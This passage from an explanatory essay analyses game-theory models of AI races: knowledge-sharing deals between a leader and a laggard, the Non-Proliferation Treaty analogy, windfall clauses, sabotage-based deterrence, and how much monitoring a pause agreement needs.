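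American competition law may block an explicit agreement to slow down. Holland & Knight's lawyers warn that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making such a deal, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

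Other current and former officials think that companies can already cooperate on safety without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests as a model a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Sharing information about accidents could help rivals agree on the size of the hazard, but the statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. Rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's game can slow down without an agreement if each sees what the other is doing and expects it to continue. If each company separately made its pace public, its rivals could see it, but they would still have to guess whether the company meant to keep to it.

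## Can the leader bargain the laggard out of the race?

A leader can also offer the laggard something in return for dropping out. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard stops doing research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs. The paper is a preliminary draft.

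### Old discoveries in return for restraint

In the model, two states build up knowledge about AI, and the gap is how many discoveries the leader is ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and yields a discovery with a fixed probability. A discovery brings a return in every later period. The two states split the return on knowledge they both have, while the leader keeps the whole return on what it alone knows.

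One discovery will be transformative AI and settle the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. Only new discoveries at the frontier can be decisive, and each has the same chance, so a laggard must catch up before it can win. After the decisive discovery, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

Research can also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, which harms both states equally, whichever one caused it. Unlike the disaster in the other models, a failure doesn't end the game. In this model, transformative AI is not itself dangerous, so a deal can reduce only the harm done before the breakthrough.

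Under the deal, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap therefore stays the same until the leader makes the decisive discovery, which it keeps. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both race from then on. The same threat supports restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing game. The leader is now certain to win. The laggard gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of knowledge without doing research. Both suffer fewer failures, because only the leader does research and the laggard uses only what the leader has already tested.

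### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

In the paper's main example, a state that does research makes a discovery 40% of the time, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A discovery brings a return of 0.9 per period, and failures in one state's research cause each state an expected loss of 0.25 per period. Winning is worth 1 per period, losing is worth −4, and each period of delay reduces the value of a payoff by 5%.

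The deal holds at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1 the laggard breaks it, and at a gap of 3 or more the leader does. Stafford and Trager show this in a chart. Our own solution of the game from their rules gives the same pattern, with these values for each state's future gains and losses:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader keeps its discoveries and races |
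|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 35.3 | 32.2 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

The value of the deal is the same in every row because the deal freezes the gap. As the gap grows, racing gets worse for the laggard and better for the leader. A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. When the laggard is three behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect.

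A large gap can also be enough to prevent a race, depending on how valuable ordinary discoveries are. This is called the hopeless laggard effect. With the example's other values, a laggard with no hope of winning still does research if a discovery brings a return of more than about 0.33 per period. Below that, it gives up without a deal. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would carry on, but the leader is willing to share with it however far behind it is, because the laggard's failures would lower the leader's payoff by 0.25 per period, which is at least half the return on one discovery. Above 0.5, half the return exceeds this loss, so the leader shares only with a laggard close enough to threaten it. If the return is higher still, there is no deal at any gap.

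### Why higher stakes can help

In a second example, Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 and find that no deal is possible at any gap. The laggard would now accept a deal even at a gap of 1, because losing no longer hurts it much. But the leader also has less to fear from a race. By our calculation, racing is now worth 36.5 to the leader, more than the 35.3 it would still get from sharing.

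Raising the cost of losing makes the leader more willing to deal and the laggard less willing. The deal therefore becomes possible at larger gaps and impossible at smaller ones:

| Gap | Cost of losing at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 to 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.1 to 12.4 |

High stakes can thus make a deal possible at some gap, but not necessarily at the rivals' actual gap. Two states two discoveries apart could keep a deal when the penalty for losing is 4, but not when it is 6. In the implementation game, where the leader has nothing to offer, raising enmity never reduces the minimum possible risk of disaster.

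### Why not simply pay the laggard?

If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take the money and go on racing. If the leader makes regular payments instead, the gap widens because the leader keeps its discoveries, and the laggard may eventually be so far behind that it would give up even without the money. The leader would then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would start racing before the gap got that wide. The leader can foresee that too, and would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap until neither side agrees to the deal at all.

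Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind. Its threat to resume racing is as strong after fifty periods as at the start, so the leader always has a reason to keep the deal.

Payments unravel in this way when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. If discoveries are slow, the laggard accepts the payments because it can expect them to continue for a long time. Payments sometimes work where sharing does not. They also have an advantage if something unforeseen breaks the deal, because by then the laggard is further behind and less likely to race.

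### Cheating on the deal

Stafford and Trager also examine what happens to the deal when one side can cheat in secret. In one version, the laggard can do hidden research while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. It can't benefit from its own discoveries until it uses them openly, and a failure would expose the hidden research. For some parameter values the laggard gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never shares anything. The laggard has no reason to cheat if transformative AI is many periods away or if failures are very likely or damaging.

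In another version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to share on a fixed schedule. An unlucky leader may have nothing left to share when a transfer is due. The laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or withholding a discovery, so there is always a chance that the deal will collapse. The deal can still be an equilibrium if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their returns are moderate, and each is unlikely to be transformative.

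These results come from computations for particular parameter values. In each version, only one side can cheat unseen, so the results don't show that a deal would survive if both could.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

*The IAEA Solution* uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its main historical example. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned that many more countries could soon have nuclear weapons. About 40 countries have since become capable of building them, but only nine have done so.

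By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology. Among them were several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. The superpowers revised the draft, and the negotiators added a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

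Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. In their reading, some countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, but most were not so close that they refused to give up pursuing one. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same treaty as an example of a gap so large that countries saw no point in racing. We can't tell from the treaty which reading is right, because it covered countries at very different distances from a bomb, and some of them also had security guarantees from a nuclear power.

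Some scholars deny that there was a bargain. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and the United States also shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. But Swango himself reports that countries refused to accept a discriminatory system without something in return. This supports the claim that the promise of help won votes for the treaty, even if the United States was not very committed to keeping it.

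A more serious objection is that civilian help spreads the ability to build weapons. Several studies find that countries receiving such help are more likely to seek and acquire the bomb. One of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons finds that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most suppliers made help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some countries to join. None of these findings is conclusive, because a country that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to seek civilian help, and one that doesn't want a bomb gives up little by joining.

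In the model, the spread of capability helps make the deal work, because a laggard that kept falling further behind could no longer threaten to race. But the model has only one laggard, which the leader sees as a threat only while the race lasts. A real leader must also consider what happens if the knowledge reaches other countries.

Several writers have proposed similar institutions for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for an international AI agency under the United Nations, which the United States and China would begin negotiating immediately and establish by 2028. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports common objections to such plans: the atomic agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and private companies play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear technology. According to *Governing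 dual-use technologies* (2024), the atomic agency can only report violations to the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond.

Weak enforcement matters less in Stafford and Trager's deal because each side can punish a violation, the leader by ending the transfers and the laggard by racing. Deciding what to share is harder. They suggest the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. They also concede that their model counts only the two states' interests. For the most dangerous technologies, everyone else might be better off with a complete ban on research.

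### A promise to share the winnings

Rivals can promise to give away part of the prize after the race instead of sharing knowledge during it. Bova and colleagues add such a promise, called a windfall clause, to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which companies give up safety to get ahead. Each company pledges to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The losers may prefer this to letting the winner keep everything, even though they don't receive the money.

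Let τ be the share of the prize that each company pledges, and let d measure how bad a company finds it for the prize to be donated, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd) and the value of a safe win by 1 − τd. The table applies these formulas to two companies that will learn each other's capability, with an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of 2 and d = 0.2. In the table, a company's payoff is 1 for a safe win without a clause and 0 for a disaster.

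| Share pledged | Effective enmity | Disaster risk | Expected payoff to each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

If the companies pledge everything, they no longer care who wins, so none of them gives up any safety. They gain from this pledge if d is below 1 minus their expected payoff without a clause, which is about 0.42 in the example. With five companies, the limit rises to 0.67 because the race they would escape is more dangerous, so they would sign even if they liked the donation less than a rival's victory.

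A company that refused to sign would still benefit if the others became more careful, so Bova and colleagues make the clause take effect only if every company signs.

Companies can also agree on a clause after they learn who is ahead. In the earlier example with a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chose a safety level of 0.5. If d is 0.4, a pledge of 62.5% is enough to make the leader choose complete safety, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.75. The leader gains because avoiding disaster is worth more to it than the part of the prize it gives up.

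Under Bova and colleagues' own formulas, some leaders would have an incentive to leave a clause in the middle of the race, although they conclude that no company would. A leader that is far enough ahead to be completely safe without a clause can only lose by keeping its pledge. With two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the leader is this far ahead in 56% of races.

The promise is even harder to keep after the race. Within the model, a winner has no reason to give the prize away once it has it, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings. Governments would face a similar problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* asks how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to trample them. If they were confident that it would win and that it wanted to trample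 them, a convincing promise might require great political effort and technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, even imperfect assurances could reduce the risk that they would start a war to prevent its victory. In Stafford and Trager's deal, the laggard doesn't have to rely on such a promise, because it gets its share while it can still threaten to race.

### Threats to disable a rival's project

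A laggard can also threaten the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They could secretly interfere with how its models are trained, attack its computers over the internet or, in the extreme case, destroy its data centres. If every state expects this response, none should make such a bid.

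*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that superpowers would probably not stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely with or without a strategy. It proposes making those threats stable enough to deter.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires that each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Critics especially doubt the second condition. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.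 A forum post, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that the deterrence strategy never settles into a Nash equilibrium and makes miscalculation more likely.

In the game that Root analyzes, the United States and China each choose whether to cooperate or sabotage, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. Supporters of deterrence hope instead for an equilibrium in which both countries threaten sabotage and neither has to use it. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable.

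### How much detection does deterrence need?

A threat deters a secret project only if the other side is likely to discover the project in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how likely discovery has to be when two countries have agreed to pause development. In this game, a country responds to cheating by resuming development, not by sabotage.

In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time, and the other gets 0.6. If the other finds out in time, it resumes development and both get 1.0. The threat to resume is credible because 1.0 is better than 0.6. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. Deterrence doesn't require near-certain detection, but at that threshold a country that cheated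 anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

With the same numbers, suppose the other country responded to cheating with sabotage instead of resuming development, leaving the cheater with 0 instead of 1.0. The required chance of discovery would fall only moderately, to 0.7/3.2, or 22%. This harsher threat would also be harder to believe. The other country would attack only if doing so was worth more to it than the 1.0 it could get by resuming development, and an attack that might start a war may not be.

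Monitoring also costs something, and each country will spend at most 1.5 on it, because that is how much it gains from a pause compared with a race. How much they need to spend depends on how long they have to discover a secret project. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, which would make a secret project faster. After one year, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. Discovering a secret project in time therefore requires more intensive monitoring, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the pause.

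Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If each country also verifies that the other is doing as much safety research as itself, the limit is 25.5 months. For comparison, under a plan by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. As in Stafford and Trager's game, a strong laggard is the hardest to keep to a deal.

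These dates depend on invented payoffs, and on the assumption that a temporary lead is worth having. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader would still finish first after resuming development. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating.

The cost of monitoring in Gan's game also includes only the resources it uses. *The Manhattan Trap* describes another drawback, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use to explain why arms control is so rare. Inspections thorough enough to prove that a country is complying can also reveal its military secrets, and a country may prefer an arms race to revealing them. The threat of sabotage would make this problem worse, because an inspector who learned where a rival's data centres were and how they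 were protected would also know how to attack them.
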